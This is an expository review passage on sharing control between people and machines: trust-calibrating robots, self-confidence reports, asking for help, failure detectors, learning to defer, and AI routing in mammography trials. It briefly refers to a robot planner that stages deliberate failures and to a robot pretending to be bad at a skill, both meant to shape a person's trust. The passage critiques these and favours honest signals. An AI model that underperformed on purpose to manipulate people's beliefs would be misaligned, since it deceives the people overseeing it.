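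Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Getting to Know One Another*, built this idea into a planner. One of them, Harold Soh, had also worked on the table-clearing robot. A person and a robot fill a shopping list together, but only the person has seen the list, and each can do things the other can't. The robot can't pick up small sweets, for example, and the person can't pick up a corrosive cleaner. Besides points for the shopping, the robot earns a calibration reward for each moment that the person's beliefs about its abilities are correct.

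The reward measures the overlap between two probability distributions,

$$\sum_i \min(p_i, q_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the real probability of each outcome and $q_i$ is the person's estimate. If the robot picks a good cup 80% of the time and she thinks it does so 50% of the time, the overlap is $0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7$. It reaches 1 when she is right. Because the robot earns this reward separately for each skill, pretending to be bad with bottles would lower it. A large enough gain elsewhere could still outweigh the loss, so a designer who wants to exclude deception entirely would need a firm constraint.

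The robot hovered above the sweets to show that it couldn't handle them, instead of trying and failing. Joshua Lee and colleagues recruited 28 people and analysed data from 24. Over the last three of five rounds, teams with this robot earned significantly more than teams whose robot inferred the person's goal but didn't model anyone's abilities ($p = .002$). Participants also reported more trust ($p = .037$), and their beliefs about the robot became more accurate. The robot was learning about the person's abilities as well, so these results can't all be attributed to the gesture. Unlike the tests of the trust-POMDP, though, the study involved real limits on the robot's abilities, and the robot communicated them without staging failures.

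Asking for help is another honest option, and it also transfers control to the human. In the experiments by Mangalindan and Srivastava, a robot collected objects while its supervisor did a second task. The team earned 3 points if the robot succeeded alone, lost 4 if it failed, earned 1 if it asked for help, and earned nothing if the supervisor interrupted it. The robot succeeded with 75% of the hard objects, so an uninterrupted attempt at one was worth 1.25 points on average, slightly more than asking. If the chance of an interruption is $q$, an attempt is worth $1.25(1-q)$ on average, so asking is better when $q$ exceeds 20%.

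The planner should account for trust because distrustful supervisors interrupt more often, but it also has to consider the robot's success rate. If the robot succeeded with fewer than 71% of the hard objects, asking for help would earn more points than trying alone at every level of trust. In the fitted model, requests for help also raised trust, while failures and interruptions lowered it. The planner scored a median of 65.75 points, compared with 57 for a robot that always tried alone, and supervisors interrupted it 16 times instead of 23. Only five people took part in that comparison, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence.

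Chen and colleagues anticipate the case for honest communication and give two reasons to doubt it. Their arm can't speak, and people may ignore a warning once they have come to trust a machine. For example, they argue that Tesla customers may ignore the company's warning to keep their hands on the wheel because the autopilot has performed well for thousands of miles. The first reason is weak, since a robot can signal by hovering, flashing a light or stopping. The second is a real problem for any robot that gives a warning and then carries on.

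The table-clearing robot could instead move the bottles and the can, then leave the glass for the person. In the simulations where it dropped the glass 90% of the time, both the trust-POMDP and the trust-maximising policy lost points on average. Leaving the glass would score 0 for that object, and the robot couldn't lose points on the others if it handled them reliably. The team would finish with between 0 and 2.9 points, depending on how often the person stepped in, compared with −1.33 for the policy that staged failures. The planner couldn't choose this option because its list of actions didn't include leaving an object alone.

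## Robots that report their own competence

The table-clearing planner could work out who should take the glass because its designers had given it the arm's success rate. A robot in an unfamiliar tunnel has no such figure and would have to estimate one. Machine self-confidence is the robot's own estimate of how likely it is to do a task well enough. It has an obvious advantage over trust as a signal for allocating control, because it directly concerns the machine's side of the expected-loss comparison.

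### Scoring a task before starting it

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) divides self-confidence into five factors, a scheme called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence.

| Factor | What it rates |
|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | Whether the software turned the operator's instructions into the right goals |
| Model and data validity | How well its model of the world matches what it observes |
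| Solver quality | How good its plan is, given the shortcuts it took to compute one |
| Expected outcomes | Whether carrying out the plan is likely to give acceptable results |
| Past experience | How it has fared on similar tasks |

One factor can be high while another is low. For example, an excellent plan for crossing very dangerous ground would have high solver quality but poor expected outcomes. So far Israelsen and colleagues have worked out detailed calculations only for those two.

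To score expected outcomes, the software simulates the task many times and records the return, or total reward, of each run. It then compares the returns with a minimum that the user considers acceptable. If $U$ is the average amount by which runs exceed the minimum (counting the others as zero) and $L$ is the average shortfall, calculated the same way, the score is

$$\frac{U-L}{U+L}$$

which runs from −1 to 1.

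*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) tested a score of this type with a simulated robot that had to cross a grid. The robot earned 100 points for reaching the goal and lost 100 for driving into a crater and 1 for every move. The researchers set the minimum return at 0 and ran 100 simulations for each map.

Say that 80 of those runs reach the goal in 30 moves, for a return of 70, and 20 end in a crater on the tenth move, for a return of −110. Then $U$ is $0.8 \times 70 = 56$, $L$ is $0.2 \times 110 = 22$, and the score is 0.44. The operator never sees this number. Software converts it into one of five labels, from "very bad" to "very good", and displays a sentence above the map, such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". (The formula above comes from Israelsen and colleagues.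 The one printed in the 2022 paper can't produce a negative score, so it could never give the two lowest labels.)

The label depends heavily on the chosen minimum. If the user needed at least 50 points, the same 100 runs would score −0.33 and the label would change from "good" to "bad".

### What operators did with the reports

Conlon and colleagues recruited 155 people online. Participants could switch freely between driving the robot by hand and letting it drive itself, or abort the task. They saw only the ground near the robot and the areas it had already explored. Debris knocked the robot off course when it drove itself, and craters ended the task whoever was driving.

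The researchers randomly assigned each participant a robot that reported either its computed label or one picked at random. They also varied how the robots drove. Some followed their plan, and others followed it only half the time and otherwise moved at random. Every participant did some tasks without a report.

Computed reports led to significantly fewer failures than no reports ($p < .0001$). Conlon and colleagues call the effect moderate and give a Cramér's V of 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 1, but their test statistic and number of tasks imply about 0.15, which is fairly small. Successes didn't rise by as much as failures fell, because people aborted more often when they saw a report. Aborting was often sensible. Participants started each task with 5 bonus points and lost all 5 for a failure but only 3 for aborting, so letting the robot drive was better than aborting only if it had more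 than a 40% chance of success.

To measure who was in control, the researchers used

$$\text{control proportion} = \frac{a_{robot} - a_{participant}}{a_{robot} + a_{participant}}$$

where $a$ counts the moves each made. If the robot makes 24 moves and the participant 6, the result is 0.6. People drove by hand much more when the label was "bad" or "very bad" than when it was "good" or "very good". They tended to follow the labels even when the labels were random.

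Control proportion measures reliance, although Conlon and colleagues treat it as an objective measure of trust. The evacuation experiments showed how far reliance and trust can diverge. In Conlon and colleagues' study, the bonus scheme gave people a reason besides trust to rely on the robot. Each manual move lost them 0.1 points, so 30 manual moves lost as many points as aborting. Because the measure equates trust with control allocation, it also can't help settle whether trust should decide that allocation.

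In the questionnaires, participants rated robots that drove well about one standard deviation higher for reliability and capability. Computed reports made no significant difference to either rating compared with no reports ($p = .25$ and $p = .06$). The reports may still have calibrated trust, because an accurate report should lower trust before a hard task and raise it before an easy one, and a single rating per set of four tasks could miss those changes. But the result suggests that an estimate of competence can change who drives without much change in how far people trust the robot overall.

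Some of the robots' reports in the experiment may also have been unintentionally overconfident. As Conlon and colleagues describe the method, the simulations assumed that the robot would follow its plan. If so, the computed reports for robots that moved at random half the time greatly overstated how well those robots would drive.

### Switching modes on self-confidence

In 2010, Roehr and Shi, in *Using a self-confidence measure for a system-initiated switch between autonomy modes*, proposed letting the robot act on the estimate itself. Their work at DFKI, a German research centre, was part of a project on robots for exploring the Moon. A robot may operate autonomously only while

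$$\kappa > 1 - \tau$$

where $\kappa$ is its self-confidence and $\tau$ is the operator's trust. Self-confidence is the estimated chance of completing the task, and it changes during the task with the robot's condition and progress. Trust stays fixed during a task. Roehr and Shi define it as the robot's success rate at a given level of autonomy, mixed with a default value until the robot has done enough runs. As in the haptic teleoperation system, "trust" here is mostly a record of reliability.

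Under this rule, a robot with a good record can keep control even when it is likely to fail. If $\tau$ is 0.9, the robot carries on until its estimated chance of success drops to 10%. An operator who would succeed 85% of the time should have taken over long before that. The problem would hardly show in Roehr and Shi's simulation, where confidence normally stayed above 0.9 and fell sharply when something went wrong. It would matter more for a robot whose chance of success fell gradually.

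The rule also has no term for the operator's ability, because Roehr and Shi assume that she is well trained. Their simulated operator fails to fix the problem in 10% of interventions, but the rule doesn't include that figure. They do cite an earlier system by Sellner and colleagues that used past data to predict success for both the robot and the operator. They also count every takeover that the operator initiates as a penalty, because it points to a problem the robot didn't detect, and this is a useful check on the robot's self-assessment.

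### Asking for help with one decision

A robot can also hand over a single choice and keep the rest of the task. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner that does this when an instruction is ambiguous. For example, someone might tell a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. A language model proposes four possible next steps, adds a fifth option for anything not listed, and gives each a confidence between 0 and 1. The software keeps the options whose confidence reaches a threshold. The robot acts if exactly one option remains and asks the person otherwise.

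The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases with known answers to decide how many options to keep. The designer collects $N$ practice scenarios, labels the correct option in each, and records the model's confidence in that option. To keep the correct option in at least a share $1-\epsilon$ of new scenarios, she ranks these confidences from highest to lowest and uses the one in position

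$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$$

as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up.

With nine practice scenarios, the model's confidence in the correct option might be 0.95, 0.90, 0.88, 0.80, 0.74, 0.65, 0.52, 0.35 and 0.10. For a target of 80%, $10 \times 0.8 = 8$, so the threshold is the eighth-highest value, 0.35. If the model then gives the plastic bowl 0.48 and the metal bowl 0.40, both options are above the threshold, so the robot asks. If it gives one option only 0.55 but no other more than 0.30, the robot still acts without asking.

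The method works because, if the new scenario comes from the same source as the nine old ones, the robot's confidence in the correct option is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks. It therefore has an 80% chance of being in the top eight, which puts the correct option above the threshold.

This argument doesn't require the model's confidence scores to be accurate, although the planner needs help more often when the model is worse. When Ren and colleagues replaced their language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, the planner still met its 85% target but needed help in 86% of scenarios, up from 67%.

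The guarantee has limits that are easy to overlook:

- It is an average over scenarios. A robot that keeps the correct option 95% of the time in dry tunnels and 65% in wet ones meets an 80% target if it encounters both equally often.
- In its basic form it is also an average over possible sets of practice scenarios, so one unlucky set can give a threshold that is too lax. Ren and colleagues used 400 scenarios and a stricter version that makes this unlikely.
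- It covers the choice of action, not its execution. In the kitchen tests the robot had the right plan 87% of the time but completed the task only 76% of the time.
- It assumes that the person answers correctly.

Much depends on the last assumption. A robot arm sorting toy food according to someone's preferences had the right plan in 76% of trials, compared with 41% without help, but it asked for help at least once in 92% of them. If a robot asks in 60% of cases and the person picks the wrong option one time in ten, the success rate could fall by up to six percentage points, and the threshold would not reflect that drop.

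The assumption is reasonable when an instruction is ambiguous, because the person knows which bowl she meant. It is much weaker when the question is how to get past a valve in the steam-filled tunnel, because she can barely see there.

### Overconfidence and unfamiliar tasks

Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. *INSIGHT* (2025) explains that the planner's method does not carry over directly because these models often fail through gradual drift or misalignment, rather than through one wrong choice from a list. *CalVLA* (2026) points out that training a model to imitate demonstrated movements does not explicitly teach it to predict whether its behaviour will succeed.

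The model assigns probabilities to its possible movements, and the average probability of the movements it selects can serve as a rough confidence score. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, checked how well such scores matched actual success in simulated tasks. For OpenVLA, one of the four models they tested, the match improved until about halfway through a task and then stalled or worsened. Late in a failed attempt, the score can stay high because it measures certainty about the next movement rather than the outcome. For example, a robot that has knocked over a bottle may still have an obvious next movement.

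Zollo and Zemel reduced the typical gap between confidence and success by up to about 40% for OpenVLA by averaging the confidence score over 20 rewordings of the instruction. The gains for other models were smaller and less consistent. They also illustrated a rule that would stop the robot if its confidence was unusually low for that stage of the task and its gripper was close to an object. The rule would have stopped one attempt before the robot touched and knocked down a wine bottle, but it would also have interrupted an attempt that succeeded.

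Other researchers train a separate detector on the model's internal activity and use conformal prediction to set the alarm threshold. *FailureSpot* (2026) fits its threshold to successful runs of familiar tasks, which limits false alarms on those tasks but gives no guarantee about missed failures. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, tested a standard conformal threshold on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Across 14 rounds of training and testing, it kept false alarms within its target in 57% to 71% of rounds on familiar tasks, but in at most 21% on unfamiliar ones.

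Some misses on familiar tasks are expected, since the standard guarantee is only an average over calibration sets. The drop on unfamiliar tasks occurs because they break conformal prediction's assumption that new cases resemble the old ones closely enough that shuffling them together would make no difference.

Podolinsky and colleagues' own method limits false alarms and missed failures together, and gives no threshold if the data can't support both limits. It gave none in 4 to 7 of the 14 rounds, depending on the target. In the remaining rounds, both limits held on familiar tasks, but on unfamiliar tasks the false-alarm limit held in only 40% to 86% of those rounds. Fourteen rounds are too few to estimate these rates precisely. Withholding a threshold is useful because the designer learns of the problem before deployment, but the method bases this on familiar tasks, so it can't reveal problems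 with unfamiliar ones.

According to a theorem in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), the loss of coverage when conditions change depends on how much the pattern of the robot's errors changes. Starting further from an obstacle may leave that pattern largely intact, but steam in a tunnel would probably change it substantially.

A second model can correct a robot's initial assessment of its own competence. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich trained such a model in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment*. It separated successes from failures well on a simulated navigation task and a robot arm, even where the initial assessment did so poorly. But the second model also learns from past tasks, so both assessments can be wrong when a situation is sufficiently new.

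### Showing the estimate or acting on it

Designers can show a robot's self-assessment to the operator or use it to switch control automatically. An operator who sees the estimate can combine it with information the software lacks, such as how tired she is or how well she knows this section of tunnel, and can ignore it if it looks wrong. But participants in the grid experiment tended to follow even random labels, and if an operator always follows the label, control changes just as it would automatically, only more slowly. Conlon and colleagues also warn that a report made before the task can go out of date while the robot is working.

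An automatic switch can respond during the task and works even if the operator is looking elsewhere. But nobody checks the estimate before it takes effect, and the designer has to decide in advance what an alarm should lead to. The answer depends on how often alarms are right. Podolinsky and colleagues use Bayes' rule to calculate this:

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta + (1-\pi)\alpha}$$

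where $\pi$ is the share of attempts that fail, $\beta$ is the share of failures that set off the alarm, and $\alpha$ is the share of successes that set it off by mistake.

If a robot fails half the time, and its detector catches 80% of failures ($\beta$) but also flags 20% of successes ($\alpha$), an alarm is right 80% of the time. If the robot improves until it fails only 10% of the time and the detector stays the same, an alarm is right only 31% of the time, and the robot would complete the other 69% of the flagged attempts. Podolinsky and colleagues suggest matching the response to the predicted type of failure, so that the robot might stop, retry or hand over to a person.

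If the robot can only carry on or hand over, and mistakes are equally harmful whoever makes them, the improved robot should hand over to a veteran who would succeed in 85% of those cases but not to a trainee who would succeed in 60%, even though the alarm is the same for both.

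## Medical imaging systems that route each case to human or machine

Whether an alarm should bring in a human depends on how well that human would do, which robot designers seldom know. Medical imaging researchers can often measure it. A radiologist and a computer can read the same mammogram, and a biopsy or a few years of follow-up then shows which was right. With enough past cases, software can learn to send each new image to whichever reader is more likely to be correct, without estimating anyone's trust.

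### Learning to defer

Deferral is a machine's decision to pass a particular case to a human. In rejection learning, an older approach, the machine defers whenever its own confidence is too low, and the designer sets the same penalty for every deferral. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) points out that this ignores how well the human would do on each case. Suppose a program that detects melanoma is poor at spotting melanomas without pigment. Rejection learning would have it send possible ones to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the program should make the diagnosis despite its uncertainty.

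Learning to defer replaces the fixed penalty in rejection learning with the human's error on each case. Rejection learning is the special case in which the human does equally well on everything. By the same reasoning, if a doctor's decisions are biased against one group of patients, a less biased program should defer to the doctor less often for that group.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best possible rule for the case where all errors are equally bad. The machine should defer when

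$$P(M = Y \mid x) \ge \max_y P(Y = y \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the image, $Y$ the true diagnosis and $M$ the human's diagnosis. The left side is the human's chance of being right about an image like this one. The right side is the machine's chance of being right if it gives the most probable diagnosis. This is the expected-loss benchmark applied to one case at a time.

To learn the rule from data, Mozannar and Sontag treat deferral as one more possible answer. The software divides a total weight of 1 among the diagnoses and the option to defer. For each training image with true diagnosis $y$ and human diagnosis $m$, training tries to minimise

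$$-\log q_y - \mathbb{1}[m = y]\,\log q_{\text{defer}}$$

where $q$ is the weight on each answer and $\mathbb{1}[m=y]$ is 1 if the human was right and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards weight on the correct diagnosis. The second rewards weight on deferring, but only for images that the human got right. With enough data, the weights become proportional to the probability of each diagnosis and to the human's probability of being right. For an image with a 70% chance of being healthy and a 30% chance of showing cancer, and a human who would be right 80% of the time, the weights are 0.39, 0.17 and 0.44. Deferral has the largest weight, so the human gets the case.

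Training the diagnosis and the deferral together also lets the machine specialise. Mozannar and Sontag imagine two groups of patients and a model too simple to learn both. The human already diagnoses the larger group perfectly. A model trained alone has to fit both groups and does badly on each. If it is trained alongside the human, it can fit only the smaller group and leave the larger one to the human.

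### Unequal errors and the cost of a reader's time

The equal-cost rule fits cancer screening poorly. More than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, so software that cleared every woman without looking at her images would be right more than 99% of the time. Radiologists' time matters too, because a shortage of experienced breast radiologists makes it hard for several countries to have two people read every mammogram, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*.

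Mozannar and Sontag's framework allows for both. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) gives a simple version in which deferral costs $\alpha$ if the human is wrong, plus a fixed charge $\beta$ for asking. More generally, the machine should defer when

$$E_M > E_H + t$$

where $E_M$ and $E_H$ are the machine's and the human's expected losses on this case, and $t$ is the charge for the human's time.

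In an example with invented numbers, a missed cancer counts as a loss of 50 units, a needless recall for more tests as 1, and a radiologist's reading as 0.2. The radiologist finds 70% of cancers and needlessly recalls 5% of healthy women. The machine would clear everyone in both groups below.

| 1,000 women with | Cancers | Cost if the machine clears them | Cost of the radiologist's errors | Cost including reading time | Who should decide |
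|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A middling score | 10 | 500 | 200 | 400 | Radiologist |
| A low score | 1 | 50 | 65 | 265 | Machine |

If all errors were equally bad, the machine should read both groups of images. In the first group it makes 10 errors and the radiologist makes 53, but 50 of hers are needless recalls. She should read these images if a missed cancer is more than about 7 times as bad as a needless recall, or 36 times if her reading time is also counted. A second radiologist would add another 200 units for reading, so correcting every mistake the first one made would only offset that addition.

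A screening programme has to choose how many needless recalls a missed cancer is worth, because no biopsy can show it. How much human time is needed also depends on how well the software estimates its own uncertainty. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, compared learning to defer with and without an uncertainty estimate. For fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, the version with the estimate passed 36% of patients to a human and the version without it passed 69%, at the same F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.

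### How CoDoC chooses a reader

Hospitals often can't retrain a diagnostic AI system because of regulation or commercial secrecy. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) present CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow), a router that works with an existing system without changing it. The diagnostic system therefore can't specialise as Mozannar and Sontag's does.

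In use, CoDoC relies only on the confidence score that the diagnostic AI gives an image, not on the image itself, the patient's age or the identity of the radiologist on duty. Depending on the score, it either accepts the AI's verdict or refers the image to clinicians, who read it in their usual way, without AI.

The designer trains CoDoC on past cases for which the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis are all known. For every possible score, the software estimates how much the clinicians' decisions would improve sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the system clears. The designer chooses how much weight each measure gets, and this weighting has the same role as the cost ratio in the screening example. CoDoC defers to the clinicians at scores where their decisions do better under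 that weighting.

Past cases with exactly the same score are rare, so CoDoC smooths its estimates by letting a case with a score of 0.62, for example, count a little towards the estimate at 0.60. *Radiologists and AI*, Ridley's report on a study of nearly 1.2 million mammogram images, describes an earlier German system that also referred difficult cases to radiologists. Dvijotham and colleagues compared CoDoC with that system's method, which searches directly for the best cut-off scores. When there are few cancers, many cut-offs fit the past cases equally well. The two methods gave nearly identical results on large datasets, and smoothing did better on a small one.

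### Fewer false alarms or fewer missed cancers

The main test used mammograms of 25,856 women from two English screening centres, taken between 2012 and 2015. Follow-up over 39 months found cancer in 414 of them. In the UK, two people read each mammogram, and a third opinion can settle the result.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
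| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

Compared with double reading, CoDoC at the first setting would have spared about 200 women a needless recall and found about three more cancers. It would also have cut human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives, although the specificities in the table imply about 21%.

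The second setting finds about 14 more cancers than double reading but needlessly recalls about 250 more women, or 18 for each extra cancer. Dvijotham and colleagues call its specificity "non-inferior" because their test allowed a fall of up to five percentage points. That margin is generous, since a five-point fall would more than double the false alarms. Finding one more cancer is worth 18 needless recalls if missing a cancer is 50 times as bad as a needless recall, as in the screening example. Even at this setting CoDoC missed 29% of the cancers, though some may not have been visible on the mammograms.

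CoDoC also did better than a single radiologist in two sets of American mammograms. Its results were mixed in tuberculosis screening, where Dvijotham and colleagues used chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh, read by radiologists and five commercial AI systems. All five systems outperformed the radiologists. CoDoC still reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of the systems, with no significant loss of sensitivity, by sending roughly a quarter to a third of cases to a radiologist. It gave no significant improvement for the other two, which were the strongest.

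To find out why, Dvijotham and colleagues gave CoDoC an unfair advantage by training it on the test cases and letting it defer in up to ten separate ranges of scores. Even then, for the two strongest systems, it did hardly better than the AI alone. No rule based only on those systems' confidence scores could have helped much. A clinic could run the same check before paying radiologists to read deferred cases.

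All of this evidence is retrospective. In simulation, CoDoC combined decisions that clinicians had made years earlier, so its results did not affect any patient's care. Google DeepMind (2023), whose researchers helped to build CoDoC, describes the medical setting as hypothetical. Google funded the work. Dvijotham and colleagues call for prospective studies, which follow patients from the start of the trial.

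### When a human and a machine do better together

A router can only choose between the two answers it has, so it can't help when both are wrong. Suppose a machine is right 90% of the time and a human 85%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1.5% of cases, and a perfect router would be right 98.5% of the time. If the human is wrong on every case the machine gets wrong, even a perfect router can't beat the machine's 90%. A real router does worse than a perfect one because it has to predict which answer is right.

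Routing is useful when radiologists and models are better at different cases. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* found that, on liver scans, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, which is severe scarring, and the model was better at diagnosing early scarring. Routing cases between them reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%.

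Other studies combine the two answers instead of choosing one. *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* describes a weighted average, much like the blended commands of a teleoperated robot. It gives the AI's answer 70% of the weight with a junior clinician and 50% with a senior one. On data from outside the original study, senior clinicians were right 96.8% of the time alone and 98.1% with the AI. But the AI alone averaged 97% across datasets, so the pair beat it by about one percentage point. The weights depend only on seniority, so a senior clinician's answer counts the same whether she finds the image obvious or baffling.

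Studies of AI advice often compare the assisted clinician only with the same clinician working alone. In *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, unaided radiologists scored 83.0% on a measure of how well they separated cancers from healthy cases. The score rose to 88.4% when the researchers combined the radiologists' decisions with the AI's in uncertain cases. This gain is useful, but it doesn't establish that the combination beats the AI alone.

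Advice from a model does not always improve decisions, even when the model and the expert have complementary strengths. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* tested medical experts on 200 cases with help from a language model built on Llama 3.1, which is now an old model. The experts did better than the model alone, and its help did not substantially improve their diagnoses. Yet the model disagreed with 28 of the experts' 38 wrong initial diagnoses and only 14 of their 162 right ones, so the expert was wrong in two-thirds of the disagreements. The model may have been wrong in many of those cases too, but disagreement would still have been a good reason to ask a second expert.

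### Trials in breast screening

The largest completed randomised trial is Sweden's MASAI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published its final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI-supported group, the AI routed each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas.

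AI-supported screening found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for double reading, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The true rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial supports the claim that AI-supported reading isn't much worse on this outcome but doesn't show that it is better. Reading workload fell by 44%, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women*.

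The MASAI trial combined routing with AI help in finding cancers. It is strong evidence for the combination but weaker evidence for routing alone, because the detection help may explain much of the higher sensitivity. A radiologist also read every mammogram, so the AI determined only how many radiologists were involved. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* adds that the trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and that most of the radiologists were experienced.

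A Spanish trial let the machine decide some cases alone. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes how Elías-Cabot and colleagues had software label low-risk examinations as normal in Córdoba's screening programme, while two radiologists with AI support read the rest. The researchers compared this with standard double reading of the same examinations, which came from 31,301 women, according to the French Institut national du cancer. Workload fell by 63.6%, and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. But recalls also rose by almost 15%, Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. About the same share of recalled women had cancer under both methods.

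The risk of clearing women automatically is easier to see in a larger group. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* used Norwegian records from 2004 to 2021. The 70% of examinations with the lowest AI scores contained 107 of the 5,977 cancers that screening had found, or about one for every 6,700 examinations. They also contained 625 of the 1,812 interval cancers. Letting the machine clear those examinations would have left these 625 undetected at screening, just as the radiologists had.

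In the British GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the live system used AI for an additional reading, which found more cancers but increased workload by 6%. The study also modelled using AI in place of one of the two readers for some cases, but did not try this live. One modelled version reduced workload by 44% but missed one cancer that routine screening had found, while a more cautious version reduced it by 37% and missed none.

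These trials sort cases by the AI's score, so they are closer to rejection learning than to learning to defer. The cut-off may not reflect a comparison with radiologists. In one simulation covered by *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, researchers set the cut-off in advance so that about half of all examinations would be cleared automatically. A programme with a workload target might reasonably do that, but meeting the target doesn't ensure that each case goes to the better reader.

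More evidence will come from a £10 million trial of AI-assisted screening that England launched in November 2026, with plans to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). Recruitment had begun by early December (The Cancer Letter, *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial*, 2026).

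### Measuring the human side

A deferral rule relies on an estimate of how often the human is right about each kind of case, and there is often little data for making one. Many records contain only one decision per case, so a correct answer could reflect an easy image or a lucky guess. CoDoC pools cases with similar scores to address this, but in one American dataset the designers had only 26 cancers for tuning. If radiologists found 22 of the 26, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 96%. The uncertainty grows when the software divides the cases by score, because each group contains fewer cancers.

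Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, arguing that people tend to make similar mistakes. Pooling provides more data but can hide differences between clinicians. For example, the machine might be right about one kind of image 85% of the time, one radiologist 92% and another 75%. A router that uses the radiologists' average of 83.5% gives all of these images to the machine, although the first radiologist should read hers.

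This problem seems modest, at least in the English data, where CoDoC improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every radiologist whose readings it had not trained on. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses groups of experts that change over time. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) cites related methods that handle missing expert decisions and control how the work is divided.

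Patients and equipment change as well. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes Google's mammography system running in the background at 12 sites in England, without affecting care. The data differed enough from earlier data that the researchers had to reset the score threshold. Dvijotham and colleagues moved an AI system trained mainly elsewhere to a new American population and retrained only CoDoC, on about 4,400 local cases. It then matched the cancer detection rate of a typical single radiologist while reducing recalls from 127 to 96 per 1,000. They also report gains after tuning on only 40 local cases, but that claim needs caution because 40 randomly chosen cases would contain fewer than one cancer on average at the local cancer rate.

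A harder problem is that routing changes the mix of images radiologists read, so their performance measured beforehand may no longer apply. Madras and colleagues assume that the human makes the same decision about an image whatever else she reads that day. In the Norwegian data, radiologists found cancer in about one examination in 170. If software had removed the lowest-scoring 70%, they would have found it in about one in 52 of those left. A radiologist who encounters cancer three times as often might recall women more readily, and might tire sooner without easy images in between. The increase in recalls in Córdoba is consistent with radiologists recalling more readily, but the AI support they received there could equally explain it.

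Performance also depends on whether radiologists are reading images for research or for actual screening. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, notes that AI did better than radiologists in reader studies, where people interpret a set of images for research, but performed similarly when compared with radiologists' past decisions in actual screening. A router trained on reader studies could therefore underestimate radiologists' performance and send too many cases to the machine.

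A programme could reduce both problems by sending radiologists a random sample of the images that the machine would otherwise decide. The sample would provide new measurements of how the radiologists and the machine perform on the same cases, and radiologists would again read some ordinary images. Reading the sample would take up some of the time that routing was meant to save.

### Why a moving robot is harder to route

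When a router sends a mammogram to a radiologist, she can read it from the beginning an hour later, and her decision doesn't affect the next woman's image. But when a robot in a tunnel hands over the steering, the operator has to work out where the robot is while it may still be moving, and her actions determine what situation comes next. A router that compares success rates one moment at a time could pass control back and forth and lose more in the handovers than it gains from choosing the better driver.

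A deeper difficulty is that designers of shared control for robots lack measurements that medical imaging provides. A radiologist and a machine can both read the same image, so the designer knows what each would have decided. But only the operator or the machine can steer a robot past a valve on a given pass, so if the machine scrapes the wall, nobody finds out whether the operator would have scraped it too. Designers can compare the two in a simulator or alternate them at random over many similar valves, but either takes more effort than looking up old readings. There is also often no equivalent of a biopsy to show whether a decision was right, because a poor steering command may cause trouble only a minute later, after several other commands.

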